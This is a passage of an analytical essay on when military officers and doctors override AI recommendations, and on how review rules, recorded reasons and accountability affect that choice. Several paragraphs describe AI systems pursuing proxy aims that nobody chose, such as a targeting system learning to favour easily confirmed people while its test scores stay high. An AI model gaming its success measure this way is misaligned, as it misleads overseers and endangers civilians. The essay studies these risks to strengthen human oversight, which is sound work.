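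McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge another exception to their conclusions. If the decision-maker's priorities differ from the designer's, pressure to follow the advice may improve decisions even though it leads her to disregard some of her evidence. A commander who cared too little about civilians might make better decisions if he were afraid to ignore a warning about them.

### What an average record hides

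The arguments for deferral rely on the machine's record, which is usually an average. Suppose a system is right in 95 per cent of its tests. It could be right 97 per cent of the time in the familiar conditions that make up 95 per cent of the tests, and only 57 per cent of the time in the rest. An officer who overrode it in unfamiliar conditions would be rejecting advice only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The merchants' success with new products suggests that overrides are most useful in such conditions, where the machine has little past data.

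Enemies can create such situations deliberately. Simpson, who supports a duty to comply, accepts that a system's record in training does not settle whether to trust it in war, because its value depends on how well it predicts an adversary who is not present in training. Enemies also change their methods. If they learn that the system picks out vehicles that stop at several houses at night, they can avoid such trips or use a civilian van for them.

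A force that always defers is easier to deceive because the enemy has to fool only the machine. Suppose a decoy would fool the system 30 per cent of the time and an officer equally often, for unrelated reasons. The force would attack the decoy 9 times in 100 if officers refused whenever they saw through it, but 30 times in 100 if they always deferred.

Errors are also more dangerous when many units make the same one. Suppose 200 patrols each have to decide whether a new kind of object by the road is a bomb. If the patrol leaders judge separately and each has a 10 per cent chance of error, about 20 of them will be wrong, and hardly ever more than 35. A shared system that misjudges only 5 per cent of new kinds of object has half that error rate. But when it is wrong, all 200 patrols are wrong if they all follow it, and a force can absorb 20 scattered mistakes more easily than 200 at once.

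Froomkin and colleagues call the medical version of this danger a "diagnostic monoculture", in which doctors and courts settle on one mechanised way of diagnosing a disease. Boards of inquiry are poorly suited to guard against it because they examine one override at a time, and in most cases the machine will have been right. The benefit of some officers thinking differently appears only across many units, so no officer can cite it in her defence.

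A system can also pass its tests while optimising for something slightly different from what its users want. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Simpson explains that it would choose a move with a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over one with an 89 per cent chance of a large win. This is harmless in Go, but he warns that the choice of what a system maximises is likely to matter greatly in real life.

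Suppose a planning system aims only to maximise the chance of success. One plan has a 90 per cent chance of taking a town and would kill 300 of the commander's soldiers. Another has an 89 per cent chance and would kill 30. The system would recommend the first plan, and it would do very well in any exercise that scored plans only by whether they succeeded. If a commander chose the second plan and lost the battle, the log would show that she had picked the option with the lower chance of success.

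Simpson also describes simulated dogfights in which an AI beat a human pilot 5–0, partly by firing head-on at close range. Human pilots avoid that manoeuvre because it risks a collision, and their training rules forbid it. The result shows that the AI was very good at winning simulated fights, but not how well that skill would carry over to real aircraft or whether an air force would accept the risk.

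Even a perfectly accurate prediction does not determine what the system should recommend. Kentucky's legislators set the cut-off for lenient bail at 14 points, but Albright notes that they could have chosen 2, which would have meant far less leniency from the same predictions. Someone must also set a cut-off for a targeting system, deciding how much certainty to require before it recommends killing a person. An officer who refuses a strike may accept every fact on the screen and object only to that cut-off, in which case the system's accuracy would not address her objection.

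Training may give a system aims that nobody chose. If developers count a recommendation as a success whenever analysts confirm the target within a day, the system may learn to favour people who are easy to confirm, such as those who carry phones, over people who are dangerous. Its test scores would stay high, so officers in the field might be the first to notice that the recommendations had become less useful, but only if they still assessed targets for themselves.

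### Lost skill, unseen outcomes and missing data

Froomkin and colleagues expect that when machines take over a diagnostic specialty, hospitals will need fewer specialists and offer fewer places to train them. They note that robotic surgery has already drawn complaints that trainees are losing surgical skill. They are arguing about what may happen and do not measure it.

Officers who never override could also lose the ability to judge when a machine is wrong. An officer learns this by forming her own view, acting on it and seeing the result. If she always follows the system, she mostly practises approving recommendations. An army might accept that loss for a task that machines do reliably, just as armies accepted the loss of horsemanship when they adopted vehicles. The loss would matter more if the enemy jammed the system and the officer had to plan the next attack without it.

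Inexperience would also make her more likely to defer. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the fear of contradicting advice affects people more when they have less experience or less information about a case. They cite studies that show similar patterns in social services and healthcare. Penalties that reduce practice could therefore lead officers to defer more in later years, even if the penalties stay the same.

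People need to see the outcomes of their decisions to learn when to overrule a machine, and in war they often don't. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarise a theoretical study of someone who finds out whether a machine was right only if she acts, as when a doctor takes a biopsy. She may never learn how accurate the machine is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely. An officer who refuses recommended strikes is in the same position, because she seldom finds out whether the man she spared was a fighter.

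Universal deferral would make the system's mistakes harder to detect. If officers always hold fire when the system warns of civilians, nobody learns how many of the warnings were false. If they always strike when it recommends a strike, the force can learn from the results only if someone investigates who died. Without an investigation, the force could record a strike on the wrong man as a success, strengthening the case for trusting the system.

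Missing outcomes also limit what the system can learn. Froomkin and colleagues consider a system that consistently misdiagnoses a set of symptoms, with doctors acting on the diagnosis every time. For those symptoms, the database would contain only cases that doctors treated for the wrong disease, so the system could not learn that another treatment works better. Neither the system nor an outside observer would necessarily detect the error. They also argue that people will still have to produce much of the training data for future systems, especially when new kinds of sensor arrive, but that fewer people will have the skill to do it.

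An armed force that retrained its system on officers' decisions would have a similar problem. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations and officers doubt 100 of them, and are right to doubt 60. If they override all 100, the log contains 60 useful corrections and 40 mistaken ones, and investigators may later be able to tell some of them apart. If the officers defer every time because they fear blame, the log contains 1,000 approvals. The developers would see perfect agreement with the system, and an investigator could cite that agreement against the next officer who disagreed.

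Machines can sometimes learn without human examples. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program, learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself and beat the original 100–0, according to Simpson. For tasks that a computer can simulate accurately, this weakens Froomkin and colleagues' argument. But Go has fixed rules and a score that both sides accept, while a simulated war depends on assumptions about how the enemy will behave. Developers need people with experience of the real enemy to tell them when those assumptions are out of date.

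## Rules that would make a justified override safe for the officer

An armed force that wants officers to use their own judgment can lower the penalty for a wrong override, raise the penalty for a wrong deferral, or change what officers see before they decide. Any of these can backfire. If a force excuses every override, officers may override carelessly, and if it demands extra paperwork for each override, they may stop making justified ones.

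### Current policy on refusing AI advice

Published policy gives an officer little idea of what would happen if she rejected an AI's advice and was wrong. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) contains no rule on overriding a recommendation. Under the policy, nobody can transfer accountability to a technology, and human judgment is central to lawful use. An officer could reasonably infer that she may reject an AI's advice, but the policy offers her no protection if she does.

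The allied wording that The Cove quotes is just as general. Besides the American and British phrases about human judgment and oversight, a NATO principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in international talks on autonomous weapons, but Australia was not one of them. An investigator could not tell from any of these phrases how to treat an officer who refused good advice.

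DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, finds in *The End of the Loop* that the United States has not expressly adopted a universal standard for AI in targeting. DiNapoli also objects to the common phrase "human in the loop" because it sets no minimum level of involvement, so an officer who glances at a screen for two seconds and presses a button counts as in the loop.

### A standard of care that includes a human

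Froomkin and colleagues consider four changes to malpractice law and reject two of them. Reviving the old rule that held doctors to the standard of colleagues in similar places would at most delay the pressure to replace doctors, because the machines would still be more accurate and cost less. Excusing doctors who never use the machine would deprive patients of better diagnoses and leave hospitals with the same financial reason to replace doctors.

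Under a third proposal, a doctor who overruled the machine would be liable only for gross negligence, meaning conduct far below reasonable care. A doctor who failed to overrule it when she should have would remain liable for ordinary negligence. This would lower the penalty for a wrong override but not for a wrong deferral. Froomkin and colleagues also considered keeping the machine's diagnosis out of evidence, but they think this would work only for a while, because jurors would come to expect it.

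The new rule could encourage too many overrides. Suppose doctors now override the machine in 20 of 1,000 cases and are right in 15 of them. Their overrides prevent 15 errors and cause 5, for a net reduction of 10. If the new rule led them to override in 100 cases and they were right in 45, their overrides would cause 10 more errors than they prevented.

Froomkin and colleagues prefer to define the standard of care as the machine's diagnosis plus meaningful review by a doctor. A patient could not win merely by showing that the doctor departed from the machine's diagnosis, but the doctor would still have to show that her decision was appropriate. A doctor who signed the diagnosis without examining it would fall below the standard. This rule would stop the penalty for wrongly overriding the machine from growing as machines improve, and it would raise the penalty for wrongly deferring for anyone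 who approves a diagnosis without thinking.

They admit that "meaningful" is vague and suggest that courts could define it case by case. This would be harder in armed forces than in medicine. Doctors can read published rulings, but officers rarely see the results of investigations into other officers, so they would not learn how much review was enough. Meaningful review also takes people, so a force that had cut its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 would have to rehire some of them or approve fewer strikes.

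### Protecting an override that has a recorded reason

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, would protect health workers who reject software's advice. Employers would have to let workers override the software when the workers judged this appropriate for the patient. An employer could not discipline them, give them a bad review or deny them a promotion for doing so. The bill would also restrict the sharing of data on how often each worker follows or rejects the software. An employer who punished a worker for a permitted override could pay up to $76,987, or ten times that for repeat violations. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) page lists only the bill's introduction in October 2025.

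The bill gives no protection against malpractice claims, the risk that most concerns Froomkin and colleagues. Officers rarely face lawsuits, so a military version would cover most of what an officer does fear, including a reprimand, a poor report or a missed promotion. But she would struggle to prove why a promotion board passed her over, since boards need not give reasons. The bill also allows employers to share override data in proceedings about negligence or violations of the law. If a military version kept this exception, most inquiries could still examine her override data.

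The bill does not require a reason for an override, but an armed force would probably want one in return for protecting the officer. The force could promise not to punish an override if the officer honestly recorded a specific reason before she knew the outcome, unless no competent officer would have accepted that reason. "There are children's bicycles outside the house" would qualify, but "it didn't look right" might not. The promise would lower the penalty for a wrong override, and the record would give investigators an account of her thinking unaffected by hindsight.

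A rule that protects officers who record their reasons for overriding could fail if only those who override have to explain themselves. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and refusing it takes a paragraph, some officers will accept to save time. An officer who had a good reason but no chance to write it down would also lose her protection, and a superior could use the missing entry against her, as Petrov said his superior did to him. A force could reduce both problems by letting officers give their reasons in a few words on a recorded radio channel and by also asking for a reason when they accept a recommendation.

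Requiring officers to get permission for an override would be worse than requiring them to give a reason. Markey told a Senate hearing that some nurses need someone else's permission to override clinical software, according to MeriTalk. A commander who had to call headquarters before refusing a strike would be in a similar position. If she had ninety seconds to decide and nobody answered, she might approve the strike.

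### Auditing both choices

McLaughlin and Spiess explain why people who depart from advice tend to face more scrutiny. A manager who hires someone against an algorithm's recommendation has to explain the decision if the new employee performs badly. If the algorithm had also favoured the candidate, the manager would have an easy explanation. An armed force could correct this by reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations as closely as it reviews overrides, which would raise the expected penalty for a wrong deferral.

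Suppose the officer at 02:47 thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the recommended strike is a mistake. She gives the harm from a wrong decision a weight of 2, whether she approves a mistaken strike or rejects a correct one. She gives a review a weight of 0.5 even if it clears her, and a further 4 if it finds that she chose wrongly. Assume for now that reviewers can discover whether she or the AI was right, and that nobody examines decisions outside the review.

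If the force reviews every override and no acceptances, refusing has an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.3 × (2 + 4), or 2.3. Approving costs her 0.7 × 2, or 1.4. The same calculation gives different answers under other rules:

| What the force reviews | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of approving | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every override, no acceptances | 2.30 | 1.40 | Approves |
| Every override, 5% of acceptances | 2.30 | 1.57 | Approves |
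| 25% of overrides, 25% of acceptances | 1.03 | 2.23 | Refuses |

The officer's doubts and her concern for the family are the same in every row. When the force reviews only overrides, she needs to be more than 81 per cent sure that the machine is wrong before refusing its recommendation makes sense for her. Also reviewing 5 per cent of acceptances lowers that threshold only to 79 per cent, while reviewing acceptances and overrides at the same rate lowers it to 50 per cent.

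Reviewing a token sample of acceptances therefore achieves very little. If the force kept reviewing every override, it would have to review more than 27 per cent of acceptances to change the officer's decision. In a unit that accepts 950 of every 1,000 recommendations, that means about 260 reviews on top of the 50 for overrides. Reviewing one in ten acceptances and one in ten overrides would take only 100 reviews and make the two choices equally risky for her.

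A disaster will start an inquiry whether or not the decision is in the sample, so equal sampling helps only with decisions that nobody would otherwise examine, such as a strike in a remote area where no one counted the dead. Reviewers often cannot find out whether a man the officer spared was a fighter, so they would have to judge her decision by what she knew at the time. McLaughlin and Spiess warn that evaluators who know the outcome may let it influence them even when they try to ignore it, so the force should remove the outcome from the files before the review. Even then, reviewers who have many acceptances to check may start to approve them as automatically as the officers accepted the recommendations.

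### Recording the officer's own view first

In the experiment about a missed brain bleed, mock jurors judged a radiologist more favorably if she had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. Passive deference fits the experiment poorly as an explanation, because the radiologist rejected the AI's warning in both versions.

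Bernstein and colleagues also expect the first reading to improve accuracy by making radiologists less likely to stay close to the AI's answer, but the experiment did not test this. The drawback, Bernstein told AJMC (2026), is that reading a scan twice takes longer. AJMC adds that nobody knows whether the procedure would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

If an armed force had officers record a judgment before they saw the AI's recommendation, they would form that judgment without its influence. The rule would probably also lower the penalty for a wrong override, if boards react as the mock jurors did. It would raise the penalty for a wrong deferral for officers who defer out of fear, because it would make their deferral visible. If an officer recorded "probably a family" and then approved the strike, a board could see from the log that she acted against her own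 view.

Officers could defeat the rule by recording "unclear" every time. The procedure is also harder to apply to targeting than to a brain scan, because the system often chooses which man the officer looks at. The display could still show her the footage and hide the recommendation and confidence score until she had answered. If ninety seconds is too short for that, an analyst could record an independent judgment during the sixteen hours of preparation and pass it to her with the file.

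### Withholding advice when the system is unsure

McLaughlin and Spiess use an example to illustrate their proposal to hide middling risk scores. The human and the system each have a number between 0 and 1, and the chance that a risky action turns out badly is the average of the two. The system's prediction is least certain when its number is near the middle of that range.

They leave the extra penalty for contradicting the system as a symbol. Suppose it is three times the ordinary cost of a mistake, and applies to a person who takes the risky action when the system's number is above one half and the action turns out badly. The number of mistakes then depends on how many scores the person sees:

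| What the person sees | Mistakes per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Every score, with no extra penalty | 333 |
| Every score, with the extra penalty | 354 |
| Only the high and low scores, with the extra penalty | 340 |
| No scores | 375 |

In the third row, the system hides the middle 41 per cent of its scores, the best option in this example, which removes about two-thirds of the extra mistakes. Hiding every score does more harm than the fear of liability did.

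The remedy changes what the officer sees and removes the wrong-override penalty wherever the system gives no advice. It works only if she treats a missing score as neutral. If the system hid scores between 0.6 and 0.9, she could infer that a blank screen meant a probable target, and she might be as afraid to contradict the blank as a number.

The system's confidence score must also be low when the system is likely to be wrong. A system may be wrong about an unfamiliar kind of vehicle and still report high confidence. This remedy would not help the officer at 02:47, because her system reported a confidence of 0.94.

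### Making the people who field the system answer for it

The Australian policy requires an "Accountable Officer" for each AI capability at every stage from research to disposal. This might be the manager who buys the system or the authority responsible for its design. The Accountable Officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the next Accountable Officer before handing over. An Accountable Officer who delegates authority down the chain of command remains accountable, and everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution.

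CSET also recommends that commanders set when, where and under what conditions their forces may use a decision-support system. Operators involved in lethal missions would have to pass an examination, and units would need regular recertification. Each unit would have an officer to record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes.

These duties could encourage an officer either to defer or to override. If a senior official has accepted the risks, an officer who follows a bad recommendation can say she trusted an approved system, which lowers the wrong-deferral penalty. But a written list of the system's limitations can help her defend an override. For example, if the file shows that developers tested the system only in open desert, she has good reason to distrust it in a crowded town.

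An officer can cite a system's weaknesses to justify an override only if she knows about them. The Australian policy requires training for users and a handover of the risk documents between Accountable Officers, but it does not specifically require anyone to show those documents to the officer who approves a strike. When a coalition partner supplies the model, Australia may not have the full test results to show her. Holding people higher up responsible therefore helps an officer most if the force must also give her an account of the system's known weaknesses and error rates that she can read before a mission.

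Someone also has to keep checking whether the list of weaknesses is complete. Froomkin and colleagues consider taxing diagnostic software to pay for a small corps of radiologists who would monitor its accuracy and produce new training data. A military equivalent would be a group of analysts who assess some targets without the software and then compare their answers with its recommendations. Because they would not be approving strikes, they would have less reason to fear disagreeing with the software. Froomkin and colleagues warn that deciding how large such a corps should be would be difficult.

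### Five procedures for an Australian unit

The article on The Cove proposes five procedures and leaves the exact wording, thresholds and paperwork to each unit.

| Procedure | What happens | Effect on an officer who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence call and response | The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and where the data came from, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising | Mixed: the data's origin may support her, but the score may count against her |
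| Bias flag | A named person flags a recommendation if the training data are of unknown origin or come from a partner, or if someone has recently updated the model | Protects her, because another person has recorded a reason for caution |
| Second pair of eyes | A second authority must agree to strikes above a set level of risk to civilians, or to any strike a partner's system recommends | Protects her if the second person shares her doubts |
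| Legal officer's script | The legal officer asks five questions and the commander acknowledges them | Protects her if an answer is unsatisfactory |
| After-action record | The unit records the model, its confidence, the checks made and any flags, and the formation's headquarters reviews the records together | Little direct effect, because only strikes lead to a record |

An officer triggers these procedures by moving towards a strike, so they make approving a strike more burdensome but add almost no burden to refusing one. The after-action record comes close to the audit of acceptances described above. It raises the wrong-deferral penalty because somebody will review her checks even after a strike that seemed to go well.

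The legal officer's first question is whether the unit can identify the target as lawful without relying on the AI. Another is whether Australian rules permit the strike, whatever standard the partner built into the tool. If the answer to either is no, the officer has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on proving the AI wrong. The last question is what she would check with ten more seconds. At 02:47 the legal officer had thirty seconds in all, or six for each of the five questions, so the exchange could easily become rote.

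The procedures would make it harder to refuse a strike if a unit applied them to refusals. If an officer needed a second person's agreement to turn down a strike, she would be in the same position as the nurses Markey described. Having to repeat "confidence 0.94" aloud just before refusing might also pressure her to approve the strike, although nobody has tested this. Because the unit records nothing when she refuses, it collects no evidence about which refusals were right. It could keep a one-line note of each refusal that reviewers may use to study the system, but not to discipline her.

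### The case for moving judgment into design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, thinks that armed forces rely on human overrides when people are least reliable. His article for the Modern War Institute uses the example of a white van. Intelligence has linked a threat to such a van, but any given white van might carry explosives or nothing dangerous. An operator looks for clues in its route, timing and distance from known threats.

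Santoro argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a person, developers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the operator is relying on intuition while tired and under stress. Critics reply that combat is too varied for any model to learn. Santoro answers that one frightened person with a few seconds to think is unlikely to handle a situation too unfamiliar for a model with extensive data.

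Santoro also thinks that individual operators should not decide how to balance missed threats against dead civilians. Suppose one officer approves a strike when she is 80 per cent sure of the target and another waits until she is 99 per cent sure. The safety of the people in the van then depends on who is on duty. He wants political and military leaders to set that balance in advance, through rules of engagement and the design of the system. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a sudden change in the kinds of target it selected.

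His proposal would extend accountability to engineers, buyers and senior leaders according to their fault. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith would bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known defect. He does not think this conflicts with the American directive on autonomy in weapons, because the directive does not specify when people must exercise their judgment.

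Santoro's argument is persuasive for operators who have almost no time and no information the system lacks, and he limits his claim about unreliable overrides to them. The argument is much weaker if a patrol has just told the officer that the van belongs to a baker. That clue might be easy to add to a model in principle, but nobody has added it by 02:47. Santoro also relies on reasoning, without any experiment or combat record comparing operators' overrides with the decisions they replaced.

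Monitoring for wider failures also depends partly on individual refusals. If ten officers in a week refuse to strike white vans because the vans looked like delivery vehicles, the monitors have good reason to examine the system. If no one may refuse, they lose that signal. The monitors would need protection too. An officer who wrongly refuses one strike may let one man escape, but a monitor who wrongly switches off the system for six hours may leave several units without warnings, and her penalty could be much larger.

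### Which overrides to protect

Even if Santoro is right about fast decisions, his argument supports different rules for different kinds of override. The law of war leaves an officer free to decline a lawful strike, so a force could let her refuse without proving that the machine was wrong. It could ask more of an officer who wanted to attack despite a warning that civilians were present, for example by requiring a specific reason and a second person's agreement. The force would deliberately make this kind of override harder, because the harm from a mistake is severe and the officer can often wait.

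Air defence needs another rule for when a missile may be seconds away. A force might require the crew to follow the system except in listed circumstances, such as a known fault or confirmation that the object is a friendly aircraft. Aviation authorities take this approach to collision alerts. An officer who overrode the system in a listed circumstance would be safe from punishment, and one who obeyed an alert despite a listed exception would have to explain why. The rule would be fair only if the system had a strong record in similar conditions, which the Patriot batteries of 2003 did not.

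The Cove's article calls for a published table that combines five phases of targeting, three speeds of decision and three roles for the AI, giving 45 entries. Defence officials would fill in the entries. In each one, they could specify whether the officer may refuse the AI's recommendation, what she must record, and who may use that record against her.
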